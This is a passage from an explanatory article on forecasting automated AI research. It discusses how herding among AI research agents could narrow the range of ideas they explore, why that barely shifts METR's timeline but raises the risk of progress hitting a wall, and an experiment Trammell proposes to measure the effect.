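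Treating research taste as a single scale also hides the problem of neglected ideas. The model's milestone for automated research is an AI that performs as well as a human team would if every member were as skilled as its best researcher. Such a team would have been poorly suited to reviving neural networks in 2000 if that researcher preferred kernel methods. Training an agent on average results tends to improve its taste in one sense, by raising the average value of its experiments, while narrowing the range of experiments it tries.

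Herding would probably have little effect on METR's forecast, which is mainly about when AI will be able to do nearly all AI research. The forecast's ranges imply that a hundredfold increase in labor multiplies research output by only 1.6 to 5. If herding cut the exponent on labor by 30%, the same increase would multiply output by 1.4 to 3.1. Kwa found that changing the relative importance of labor and compute hardly changes the date, since both are growing fast.

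Variety matters more for one of the conditions of that forecast. Kwa expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress is deliberately slowed or "hits a wall". A wall would mean, among other things, no breakthroughs in architecture and no useful new ways for laboratories to spend their resources. He adds that even one or two new directions to scale up could keep progress going. A workforce that explored only popular methods would be more likely to hit that wall, and the formula cannot represent this risk.

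Trammell suggests an experiment that could start to fill the gap. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much faster each group makes progress over a fixed period. They could see when additional agents begin to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools delay this. Running each group twice, once with free choice and once with assigned directions, would show how much of the lost progress comes from herding. The problem would also have to include some methods that do well only at a large scale. If an hour were enough to show whether any idea works, agents could score well without trying the kind of idea that the field neglected in 2000.
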